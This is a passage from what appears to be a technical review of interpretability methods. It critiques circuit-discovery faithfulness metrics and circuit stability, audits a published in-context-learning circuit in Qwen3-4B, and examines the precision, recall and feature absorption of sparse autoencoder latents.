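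Many of these circuits did equally well. For the greater-than task, EAP-IG produced 30 different circuits with 235 edges each. On average, they gave a valid year on 99.70% of prompts, compared with 99.67% for the published circuit.

They gave each circuit two scores. The first was faithfulness, measured by KL divergence from the full model on one set of prompts. The second, Q, was the share of new prompts on which the circuit gave the model's own answer (or, for greater-than, a valid year). A pair is misranked if the circuit with the lower Q has the better faithfulness score. With resampling as the ablation, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of the pairs:

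| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in Q among misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 points |

The losses are small. Geng and colleagues used 100 test prompts with three replacement prompts each, or 300 pairs. On a task with one answer per prompt, one changed answer therefore moves Q by a third of a point, and a loss of 0.87 points is fewer than three answers. The rates include differences of any size, so some misrankings could result from chance differences between the two sets of prompts. But when the researchers made alternative circuits by swapping parts of the published ones, 333 of 2,879 misrankings under resampling involved a loss of at least 5 points.

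Another problem is that Q cannot measure a circuit's behaviour independently of ablation, because running a circuit always requires replacement values. Geng and colleagues used resampling for Q throughout. When they also used it for faithfulness, the two scores differed only in their prompts and their criteria for a good match.

A circuit with a lower Q isn't necessarily a worse explanation. Suppose the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 prompts, and only one other name is possible. Circuit A gives the correct name a probability of 0.6 every time. Circuit B matches the model exactly on 98 prompts and gives the correct name 0.45 on the other two. A's top answer always matches the model's, so its Q is 100%, compared with 98% for B. But A's average KL divergence from the model is about 0.23, while B's is about 0.01. B is more faithful despite its lower Q, and it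 is hard to see why it should be the worse account of what the model computes.

Across the four tasks and methods, the misranking rate was 18.0% when faithfulness was measured with resampling, 27.6% with averages and 41.2% with zeros. Q used resampling in all three cases, so part of the increase arises simply because scores from different ablations disagree. The increase therefore doesn't establish that resampling gives the right ranking.

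Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. As with spoofing, the replaced signals change how the remaining parts behave, so a circuit can score well because it happens to work well with the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness misranked on both sets of prompts and whose Q differed by at least half a point. They restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and checked whether the circuit with the higher Q now scored higher on faithfulness. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 that had used resampling. In 60 pairs, it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections, typically the inputs to a single component.

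This shows that a ranking can depend on a few replaced signals, but it is weaker evidence that those signals caused the original error. The search tried up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, which gave a close ranking many chances to flip. However, a set counted only if it also worked on unseen prompts. Repeating the search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily it turns a right ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may contain information that the circuit would never compute on its own.

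Changing the measure did not solve the problem. Under resampling, logit difference misranked 16.4% of pairs and probability difference misranked 17.6%. A slightly higher faithfulness score is therefore a poor reason to keep one circuit and discard another of the same size.

### Variation between prompts and between samples

Some of the variation between circuits comes from the prompts used in the search. Discovery methods usually average each edge's importance over many prompts and keep the edges above some cut-off. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much this importance varies. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP), it often exceeded the mean.

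When an edge's importance is averaged over 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 5% of the mean if the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. Two edges of similar importance can easily swap ranks between samples of prompts. If the cut-off for inclusion lies between them, the circuit found from one sample includes the first edge and the circuit found from the other includes the second.

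To see how this affects whole circuits, they repeated the search on 100 bootstrap datasets for each of three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made each dataset by drawing prompts from the original with replacement until it was the same size, which repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of them on average. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56, the same as for two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges. It was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts.

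Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of low overlap. If the search is unstable because there are too few prompts or the estimates are noisy, more data or a better method could help. If several circuits satisfy the criteria equally well, even unlimited data would not settle the choice between them. Their experiments measure the instability, and the results are consistent with several circuits satisfying the criteria equally well but do not prove it.

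Many of their circuits also matched the model too poorly to count as rival explanations. The bootstrap circuits disagreed with the model on 44% of prompts on average. For IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing the search settings produced circuits with 3 to 12 edges, some with almost no overlap, but each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The copying task provides stronger evidence of rival explanations, because its circuits differed from one another while preserving most of the model's accuracy.

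Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Two circuits with 100 edges each would need to share about 89 of them to reach 0.8. The circuits in the copying task fell short of 0.8 in all five models, even between samples of the same band. Yet when the Darmstadt researchers tested circuits from one sample on prompts from another, accuracy averaged between 99.0% and 101.7% of its original value. Low stability is a good reason to distrust the list of edges, but the circuit may still work well.

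### What sufficiency and necessity leave open

A faithful circuit is sufficient for the behaviour when everything outside it is replaced in the chosen way. This doesn't show that the circuit is necessary, because another circuit may also be sufficient. Even a circuit that passes tests for both sufficiency and necessity may not be unique. Suppose the model sends a signal through head X, and then through either A or B, to the output. The circuits {X, A} and {X, B} are each sufficient. Removing either circuit destroys the behaviour, because it removes X, which both routes need.

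The copying circuits have this property. Removing the selected edges reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than 0.5% for the other six, although many of the circuits differed greatly. The complement test catches an omitted route only if that route still works after the whole circuit is removed, so here it misses B, which doesn't work without X. Removing only A from both the circuit {X, A} and the full model would reveal the omission, because the model could still use B.

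Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the general problem in terms of causal inference. The available experiments may leave an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that all predict the same results. *Position* compares this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. If ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, the experiment supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but *Position* calls this "not yet a unique localisation".

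Having more than one valid circuit complicates the counting of missing and extra edges. Suppose two circuits have 10 edges each, share 6, and pass the same tests. If a researcher treats the first as correct, the second has four false positives and four missing edges, so its precision and recall are both 0.6. If the researcher treats the second as correct, the first gets the same scores. Either way, the researcher counts a harmless difference between valid circuits as eight mistakes.

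Whether an edge is missing therefore depends on the claim:

- If the claim is that the circuit is one sufficient way to produce the behaviour, {X, A} lacks nothing and B is an alternative to A.
- If the claim is that the circuit contains everything the model can use for the behaviour, {X, A} is missing B.
- If the claim is that the circuit contains only what every sufficient circuit needs, A is an extra part and only X belongs.

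The completeness test corresponds to the second claim, so applying it should rule out some of the circuits that seem equally valid, but it can't be used to choose between different interpretations of the same parts.

A common reply is that different circuits may still carry out the same algorithm. If A and B both copy a name to the same place, the explanation "find the name, then copy it" is correct for both, and the choice between them matters little. The copying results partly support this. Most of the previous token heads and induction heads appeared in the edges shared by all five conditions. The Darmstadt researchers also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In models with more than 70 million parameters, the swap produced the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked about as well as swaps within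 one.

A claim that two circuits share an algorithm needs its own evidence. In the XOR network, two different algorithms matched the same neurons perfectly. Sharing components doesn't prove it either. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of IOI in which the same head carried different internal signals for different sentence templates. Someone who claims a shared algorithm should name its intermediate steps, swap the corresponding signals between the circuits, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If it does, they can make a claim about the algorithm without specifying which of the interchangeable parts carries it out.

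### Repeating the search

Researchers can repeat the search with the same settings on several samples of prompts to see how much of a circuit depends on one run. The Darmstadt researchers recommend at least three samples, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 ACDC circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly ten GPU-hours each. Faster methods such as EAP make 100 bootstrap runs practical.

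The researcher can then keep the edges that appear in most runs. This removes many accidental choices, but it can also remove something essential. Suppose all five runs find X, followed by A in two runs, B in two and C in one. None of A, B and C appears in most runs, so the combined circuit contains only X and fails, although every individual circuit worked. The combined circuit therefore needs its own faithfulness test, with only the selected edges in place. If it fails, the researcher can look for parts that replace one another across runs and report the circuit as X followed by A, B or C. Ablating the alternatives one at a time and then together will show whether they are interchangeable.

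It is unclear how much voting helps. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports in its text that majority voting raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but a summary table lists the same gain for the union of the circuits. The union keeps every edge that any run found, so it should score higher simply because it is larger.

The researcher should then test each circuit on prompts from the other samples and conditions. If two circuits have different edges but work equally well on each other's prompts, the difference is not evidence of two mechanisms. If one works in both conditions and the other in only one, the second is probably missing something. Repeating the comparison with another reference value shows whether the result depends on the ablation, provided the circuits still perform well enough to show a difference.

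The results should include the average overlap between runs, the range of scores and an interval for any difference between conditions. The interval has to treat each sample as a unit, because comparisons that share a circuit or a set of prompts are not independent. In the task with "is" and "are", the Darmstadt researchers tested for an own-band advantage by swapping the labels of the three bands within each of three samples. This allows only 6³ = 216 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value was about 0.005. With so few samples, the results should also include the smallest difference the test could have detected.

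## A worked audit of a circuit for in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task, such as labelling, from examples in the prompt. For example, a prompt might list a dozen sentences, each followed by an arrow and a label, with "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments. Given another complaint and an arrow, the model answers "bar", although nothing in its training gave the labels these meanings. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) claim to have found the circuit for this in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their preprint suits an audit because it gives random controls for most results and reports several failed predictions and an error in its own earlier tests.

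### The claim

The prompts contain short sentences from two classes, with up to twelve examples. The measure is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). A margin of 1 nat means the correct label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

The claimed mechanism works like a lookup table. The model stores the class of each example sentence at the label that follows it. At the final arrow, it works out the class of the new sentence, finds the labels stored with the same class and copies them. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao assign the work to these heads:

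| Group | Number and layers | Claimed role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 16, layers 1–9 | Detect that a label has occurred before |
| Writers | About 20, layers 10–23 | Copy the class of each sentence onto its label |
| Pooling heads | Layers 20–23 | Bring the repetition signal to the final arrow |
| Query heads | 22.10 and 23.26 | Write the class of the new sentence |
| Readers | About 90, upper layers | Find the matching labels and copy them |
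| Brakes | 24, layers 22–34 | Lower the score of the most recent label |
| Copiers | Last six layers | Turn what the readers copied into logits |

The repetition signal controls how much the readers copy. If no label occurs twice, they attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and copy little.

The limit of twelve examples matters because a formula for the readers' attention, fitted on prompts with twelve examples, overestimated attention for more than 90% of heads on prompts with eighteen.

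The circuit that Gao and Gao first tested was also smaller than the one they describe. It had 67 heads of all kinds, but their description includes about 90 readers alone, so by their own account the tested circuit left out some readers.

### What the main test covers

Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of all heads except the listed ones, but only at the final arrow. Every head ran normally at the label tokens, where the model stores the classes. As Gao and Gao acknowledge, the test covers how the model reads the stored information, not how it stores it. Keeping the writers and duplicate-token heads at the final arrow reveals little about them, because they are claimed to act earlier in the prompt.

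The MLP blocks apparently kept running too, although the circuit includes only the late ones. On a later set of prompts, removing the MLP blocks outside the circuit lowered the margin by 1.1 nats with invented labels and by 3.8 nats with meaningful ones. A full account of the behaviour would have to include those blocks.

The evidence for the storage step comes from activation patching. When Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, Qwen's margin changed by −7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer reproduced this change exactly, but Gao and Gao point out that the same would happen in any transformer, even an untrained one. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so replacing everything that later tokens can read from them has to reproduce the other run. Patching only some layers is more informative. Patching just the values at the label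 tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the change, which supports the claim that the model reads the label's identity there.

To test whether the labels also store a class, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class. This changed the margin by −2.87 nats, and patching only the keys at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced −2.35 nats of that change. Substituting a different sentence of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. These results are good evidence that the model stores the class at the label, but the evidence for the list of writers is weaker. The top twenty writers together accounted for between 64% and 92% of the effect, yet removing six named writers did no more damage than removing six random heads from the same layers.

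### The reference value and an earlier error

Gao and Gao report most results for two kinds of label, symbols (such as "foo" and "bar") and rare words (such as "quil" and "zorp"). When the replacement values were averages over natural text, the margin for symbols was −0.88 with the circuit alone, −0.79 with a random set of heads of the same size, and −0.81 with no heads at all. For rare words, the margins were −0.79, −0.83 and −0.82. These results alone would suggest that the circuit is worthless.

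The replacement values caused the problem. The natural-text averages were 2.5 times further from the heads' own outputs than averages over the task's prompts were. Replacing the outputs of about a thousand heads with the natural-text averages gave the late layers inputs unlike any they normally receive, so no set of heads could work. With averages over the task's prompts, the test can distinguish the circuit from random heads.

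Even averages from the right task can be misleading. The dataset stores each prompt several times in a row, with the same sentences but different labels. Gao and Gao at first took the replacement values for resampling from the next prompt in the list. When the labels were symbols, the next prompt was the same except for another invented pair of labels, so the supposedly disabled heads still carried information about the right answer. In a later set with meaningful labels, the next prompt swapped the two labels, so the same heads carried information about the wrong answer. The mistake could therefore raise or lower the score.

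After the replacement prompts were matched by label pair, the margin for a 79-head circuit on symbol labels fell from 0.49 above the intact margin of 0.55 to 0.28 below it, or from 189% of the intact margin to 49%.

The correction may be incomplete. Gao and Gao say that 0.49 is the only old value left in the preprint. But an appendix gives a result of 0.46 above intact for a circuit of 91 heads, without explaining which 12 heads it adds to the 79. This result is so close to 0.49 that it may come from the same mistake, so it is safer to ignore it.

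### Seventy-nine heads

The 79-head circuit consists of the original 67 heads plus 12 that Gao and Gao found by removing other heads one at a time. With matched resampling, its margin is 0.28 below the intact model's for symbols and 0.47 below for rare words. The margin for the run with no heads is 0.69 below the intact model's for symbols and 0.95 below for rare words.

| | Symbols | Rare words |
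|---|---|---|
| Intact margin | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| Margin with the 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Margin with no heads | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Share of the intact margin | 49% | 59% |
| Share with the no-heads run as zero | 59% | 51% |

For symbols, the last row is (0.27 + 0.14) / (0.55 + 0.14) = 59%. Gao and Gao write that the circuit keeps about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label. Under resampling, each way of calculating the share gives about 60% for one kind and about 50% for the other, so "between 50% and 60%" would be more accurate. With matched averages instead of resampling, the shares of the intact margin are 60% and 77%.

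The uncertainty is larger than these differences. The 95% interval for the symbol result runs from 0.50 to 0.09 below the intact margin. If we treat that margin as exact, the circuit retains between 9% and 84% of it.

The circuit still clearly outperforms a random set of heads of about the same size from the same layers. The random set scored 0.65 and 0.98 below the intact model, no better than having no heads. The circuit's heads therefore account for much of the readout, but the circuit is incomplete.

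Part of the loss comes from layers 0 to 19. Removing the unlisted heads there lowered the margin by 0.16 for symbols and 0.29 for rare words, although only one of the 640 heads in those layers lowered it by more than 0.03 when removed alone. Gao and Gao attribute the loss to hundreds of tiny contributions, but their own results show that effects measured one head at a time can greatly understate the combined effect. In layers 22 and 23, the individual effects of the unlisted heads on rare-word prompts added up to a loss of only 0.01, but removing the heads together lowered the margin by 0.36.

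The explanation of the gate is also incomplete. Removing the sixteen duplicate-token heads moved the repetition signal only about halfway to its value on prompts without repeated labels, and Gao and Gao say they do not know where the other half comes from.

### One hundred and eighty-nine heads

Gao and Gao later studied labels with meanings of their own, such as "animal" and "food", and found 110 more heads that matter for them. This brought the circuit to 189 of Qwen's 1,152 heads. On the earlier prompts, the larger circuit outperformed the intact model by 0.89 nats for symbols and 1.26 for rare words. Gao and Gao conclude that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

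That doesn't follow under the completeness criterion of Wang and colleagues, which they cite, because the circuit and the model differ even when nothing is removed. A run with no heads is closer to the intact model than the circuit is, differing from the model by only 0.69 and 0.95.

The overshoot suggests that the circuit omits heads that oppose the correct answer. Removing the unlisted heads in layers 20 to 27 raised the margin by 0.40 for symbols and 0.99 for rare words, and removing those in layers 28 to 35 raised it by 0.35 and 0.65. Together, these gains are about as large as the overshoot. Gao and Gao describe the unlisted late heads as brakes on balance, even though the claimed circuit includes a group of brakes.

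The search method made this omission likely. In layers 16 to 27, it selected only heads whose removal lowered the score by more than 0.03 nats, so it would have excluded heads whose removal raised the score. LayerNorm's rescaling could also explain some of the overshoot. Repeating the test with the scaling factor held fixed would show how much.

It is defensible to make the narrower completeness claim that the late heads outside the circuit, taken together, do not help the model give the correct answer. But a band of layers whose removal raises the margin may still contain useful heads, if other heads in the band lower the margin by more.

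Overshooting also affects comparisons between discovery methods. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares its new method with MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB. MAttr had the larger area under the faithfulness curve, mostly because its circuits overshot. On closeness to the intact model, where the maximum total was 12, MAttr scored 1.0 and the new method 9.1.

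But a low distance score doesn't always mean that a method chose the wrong parts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that correctly including components that oppose the answer can lower a method's score, because those components reduce the circuit's performance. This may have happened with the 79 heads, which included the 24 named brakes but left out many readers.

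The larger circuit does better on the prompts that led to its extra heads. Gao and Gao swapped meaningful labels to separate the part of the margin that depends on the examples from the part that depends on the words' meanings. Under resampling, the 189 heads kept all but 0.16 of the 2.87 nats that depend on the examples, while a random set of heads kept none. The final circuits in the other two models have 122 and 163 heads. SmolLM3's circuit overshoots by 0.87 for symbols and 1.01 for rare words. Llama's circuit overshoots by 0.75 for rare words but only 0.03 for symbols, the closest match of the six.

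All these results are averages, so they don't reveal how often the circuit and the model choose the same label.

Gao and Gao ran a version of the complement test on the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B. Removing the same 189 heads reduced performance by 0.61 nats for symbols and 1.00 for rare words, compared with 0.60 and 1.00 for removing every head. The heads outside the circuit apparently can't do the task without it, at least in that model.

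### Whether the listed heads are needed

No single head is necessary in the intact model. The largest loss from removing one was 0.14 nats, for query head 23.26, and no reader cost more than 0.09. Removing whole groups had much larger effects, which Gao and Gao confirmed on new prompts:

| Heads removed | Change in margin | Random heads, same number and layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers, Qwen | −0.74 | +0.02 |
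| 24 brakes, Qwen | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| 20 readers, Llama | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| 24 brakes, Llama | +1.90 | +0.12 |

These results are convincing for each group as a whole, but any group could contain heads that do nothing. Gao and Gao argue that the model needs many heads because none directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven. That rules out a single responsible head, but it doesn't show that all 189 listed heads are needed. Their amplification experiment is better evidence that the readers aren't interchangeable. When they removed seventeen of the twenty readers and multiplied the output of the other three by four, they recovered only about half of the loss for rare words and an eighth for symbols.

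Some of the 79 heads have little support. Four came from the search in the early layers, and removing that search's four strongest heads together reduced performance by only 0.06 nats for rare words and 0.02 for symbols.

Gao and Gao say they did not run the conditional minimality test, which could change the verdict on heads whose importance is hidden by compensation. For example, when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the IOI name movers, the effect was 0.14, against 0.74 for their backups. When they also held various later components at their normal values to prevent compensation, the name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60. To test the readers this way, one could remove nineteen of the twenty, then remove the last and compare the further loss with the loss from removing a random head.

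They also did not measure the damage to unrelated tasks, so some of the 189 heads may contribute to prediction in general. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this kind of damage in Qwen3-1.7B by removing the heads that one version of EAP-IG ranked highest. On four of five tasks, this disrupted the target task about as much as the best methods did. But on three of the five, it damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target.

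| Possible error | Test | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing heads that help the answer | 79 heads alone, matched resampling | 49% to 59% of the margin retained | Under-inclusive |
| Missing heads that oppose the answer | 189 heads alone, matched resampling | 0.89 and 1.26 nats above intact | Under-inclusive; the claim of completeness fails |
| Missing heads in the storage step | Patching at the label tokens; no circuit-only run | Class and label are stored there | Step supported, list of heads untested |
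| A separate route outside the circuit | 189 heads removed, instruction-tuned Qwen | Same loss as removing every head | No sign of one in that model |
| Unnecessary groups | Readers or brakes removed together | Much larger effects than random heads | Both groups belong |
| Unnecessary single heads | One head removed at a time | At most 0.14 nats lost | Undecided without the conditional test |
| Heads that serve every task | None | No data | Undecided |

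## Testing whether a feature fires when it should and only then

Precision and recall measure a feature's false positives and false negatives, as they do for the edges of a circuit. If a researcher claims that an SAE latent represents the property "starts with S", precision is the proportion of the latent's activations that occur on words starting with S, and recall is the proportion of those words on which it fires.

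If the latent fires on 40,000 words in a corpus and 36,000 of them start with S, its precision is 0.90. If the corpus contains 50,000 words that start with S, its recall is 0.72. Papers on SAEs often call recall "sensitivity" and often combine it with precision in the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.80 here.

Precision depends on how common the property is. Suppose one word in 1,000 has the property, and a latent fires on 90% of the words with it and 1% of the words without it. In a million words, the latent fires correctly on 900 and wrongly on 9,990, so its precision is 8%. On a test set in which half of the words have the property, the same latent has a precision of 99%. Researchers should therefore measure precision on natural text, or on a sample reweighted to match it.

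### What the strongest examples leave out

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. Say latent 4,012 supposedly represents references to dogs and fires on 10,000 words in a corpus. A researcher sorts these by strength and checks 100 from each band (the numbers are invented):

| Activation | Words in the corpus | Refer to a dog, out of 100 checked |
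|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1,000 | 98 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 80 |
| Weak | 6,000 | 40 |

Precision is 98% among the strong examples, but over all activations it is 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 58%. The researcher could narrow the claim to strong activations, but recall would then fall because the latent fires only weakly on many real references to dogs.

In their preprint *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) describe a real latent with several meanings. It fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about Autobots, the robots of the Transformers franchise. Someone who read only the mathematical examples would describe it wrongly. Activating examples alone also cannot reveal recall, however many one reads, because the latent fired on all of them.

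### Labelled data and a probe

The most direct way to measure both errors is to collect inputs whose labels don't depend on the latent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, did this for first letters, which are easy to label:

1. They gave the language model Gemma-2-2B prompts that ask for a word's first letter, and saved the residual stream at the word itself.
2. On 80% of the words, they trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that reads the letter from the saved activations.
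3. For each letter, they chose the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. (A latent's encoder direction determines when it fires, and its decoder direction is what it adds to the reconstruction.)
4. They measured the precision and recall of the probe and the latent on the other 20% of the words.

The probe shows whether the activations contain the property. If the probe also fails on a word, the latent may not fire because of the model rather than the SAE. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this family of models, no SAE's latents matched the probes. SAEs with few active latents per input tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with many active latents tended to have latents with low precision and high recall. The average F1 score was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and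 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating this as an optimum, because the results differed between letters.

Low recall can also mean that the property is split between latents. In one of these SAEs, one latent fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on words starting with a capital "L". Each misses many cases, but together they cover the property well. To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on up to 15. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. A researcher who finds a split can still make the claim about the pair of latents instead of a single one.

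For almost any small set of labels, an SAE with 16,000 latents will contain some that match by chance, so the final score should come from inputs not used to choose the latent. Peng and colleagues also choose the activation threshold on the training data before they score the latent on new data. The greater limitation is that labels exist only for properties someone has already thought of.

### Scoring a written description

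A language model can supply labels where none exist. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) traces the standard procedure to work on neurons by Bills and colleagues. In this procedure, one language model reads texts on which the latent fires and writes a description, such as "references to dogs". Another model uses the description to predict whether the latent will fire on new texts. The researcher then compares the predictions with the actual activations.

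The score depends on the choice of new texts. If one text in 1,000 refers to a dog, 50 random texts will probably contain no references to dogs, so a latent that misses half of all such references could still get an excellent score.

To test recall more directly, some researchers have a language model write new texts from a latent's description, or search a dataset for texts that fit it, and check whether the latent fires on them. A low score may mean that the latent is unreliable or that the description is too broad, for example because a latent described as representing references to dogs actually represents dog breeds. The difference hardly matters for testing the claim "this latent represents references to dogs", which is wrong either way, but it does matter for judging the latent itself.

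### Generating texts like the ones that fired

Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by not using a description. For each latent, they collect 15 activating snippets from 2 million tokens of text, each cut to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. Ten are the snippets that activate the latent most strongly, and the other five are a sample weighted by activation strength. GPT-4.1-mini reads the snippets and writes ten new texts of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new texts on which the latent fires.

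They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Of 10,000 latents sampled, 2,061 qualified for the test. The others fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, or stopped firing on more than 10% of their own examples after the cut. Most of the 2,061 had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in the standard procedure, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24, so the description score only weakly predicts sensitivity.

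With only ten texts per latent, some low scores will arise by chance. If all 1,347 latents had a true sensitivity of 0.8, about 44 would still score 0.5 or less. But we would expect fewer than one to score 0.2 or less, so chance can't explain the 23 that did.

Low scores could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts. To check this, human judges compared 102 texts with activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a latent, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the examples and only one as unrelated. For texts that had activated the latent, they rated 83% as indistinguishable. All 16 texts written for other latents got one of the two lowest ratings. The generated texts also rarely copied long passages. This is good evidence that the latents failed to fire when they should have, at least for the easily described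 latents in this check.

But the method measures recall only within the kind of text that already activates the latent. Suppose a researcher labels a latent "harmful requests", but it fires only on requests about weapons. The generated texts will also be about weapons, so the latent will score highly even though it misses requests for help with fraud. To find that omission, the researcher needs examples chosen to fit the label.

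### Feature absorption

Some misses follow from the way SAEs are trained. Suppose a latent for "starts with S" fires on "sun", "salt", "seven", "sister", "song", "silver" and "street" but not on "short", "snake" or "Spain". Each of the last three words has its own latent, which fires instead. If the general latent fires on nothing else, its precision is 1, but its recall is 0.7. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

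The cause is the training penalty on active latents. Let *s* and *t* be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that the activation for "short" is *s* + *t*. The SAE could use one latent for each direction, with strengths totaling 2. It could also point the "short" latent halfway between *s* and *t* and use it alone, at a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the single latent incurs a smaller penalty. Merging the two directions causes no error because "short" always starts with S.

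Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on synthetic data made from four features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When the researchers changed the data so that feature A occurred only together with feature B, the latent for B stopped firing when both were present, and the decoder direction of the latent for A became the sum of the two features' directions.

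Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. In one SAE, latent 6510 detects words starting with S with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which represents the word "short", fires instead. It is about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe direction as latent 6510 is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After they removed the probe direction from latent 1085, ablating it had no significant effect.

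To measure absorption, they first find the latent or group of split latents for a letter. They then take the words on which all of these are silent but the probe is right, and ablate the other latents. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect points at least slightly in the probe's direction and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of any other latent. The score is:

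absorption rate = absorbed words / words that the probe classifies correctly as having the property

In the invented ten-word example, the rate is 3/10 if the probe gets all ten words right. It falls to 2/10 if two latents split the effect for "Spain", because neither then stands out. Chanin and colleagues think their measure is probably an underestimate, both for this reason and because it ignores cases in which the general latent fires only weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablations at the word itself have little effect.

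The benchmark SAEBench measures absorption without ablation. It calculates how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, according to *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025). This method works in every layer but, unlike ablation, doesn't show that the model uses the contribution. Gupte and colleagues treat higher absorption scores as better, while a later paper from the same group treats a lower rate as better, so readers should check which convention a published score follows.

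### Larger and newer SAEs

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. On Tian and colleagues' test, average sensitivity also got worse with size, dropping from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. It fell with size in all seven designs they compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of different sizes to counter the problems of large ones. But latents can miss cases for reasons other than absorption, so a fall in average sensitivity doesn't show how much absorption a design has.

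Peng and colleagues found a more hopeful result. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and followed the latents for prefixes such as "a", "ab" and "ap". The table shows the recall of the "a" latent in two of the SAEs, and the recall of the more specific latents in the larger one.

| Prefix | "a" latent, 512 latents | "a" latent, 2,048 latents | Specific latent, 2,048 latents |
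|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| ap | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| as | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.78 |

In most of these cases, the specific latents fired instead of the "a" latent, but the "a" latent's F1 rose again in still larger SAEs. Across prefixes, places and species, the average F1 at every level, from general to specific, was highest in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

This seems to contradict the finding that absorption gets worse with width, but Peng and colleagues also allowed more active latents in their larger SAEs, up to 128 per text, and only 32 in the smaller ones. When they allowed the smaller SAEs the same number, the dip in the "a" latent's F1 disappeared. The penalty on active latents may therefore matter more than dictionary size. It is less clear whether the general latents also return in SAEs trained on the inner layers of a language model, because an embedding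 of a whole text is a different kind of vector from the residual stream at one word.

### Whether the model uses the property

A latent can have perfect precision and recall for a property that the model never uses. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, list this as a separate kind of failure, in which a latent fires on the right inputs but ablating it no longer changes the model's behaviour. They raise it for models compressed by deleting weights, but it could happen in any model.

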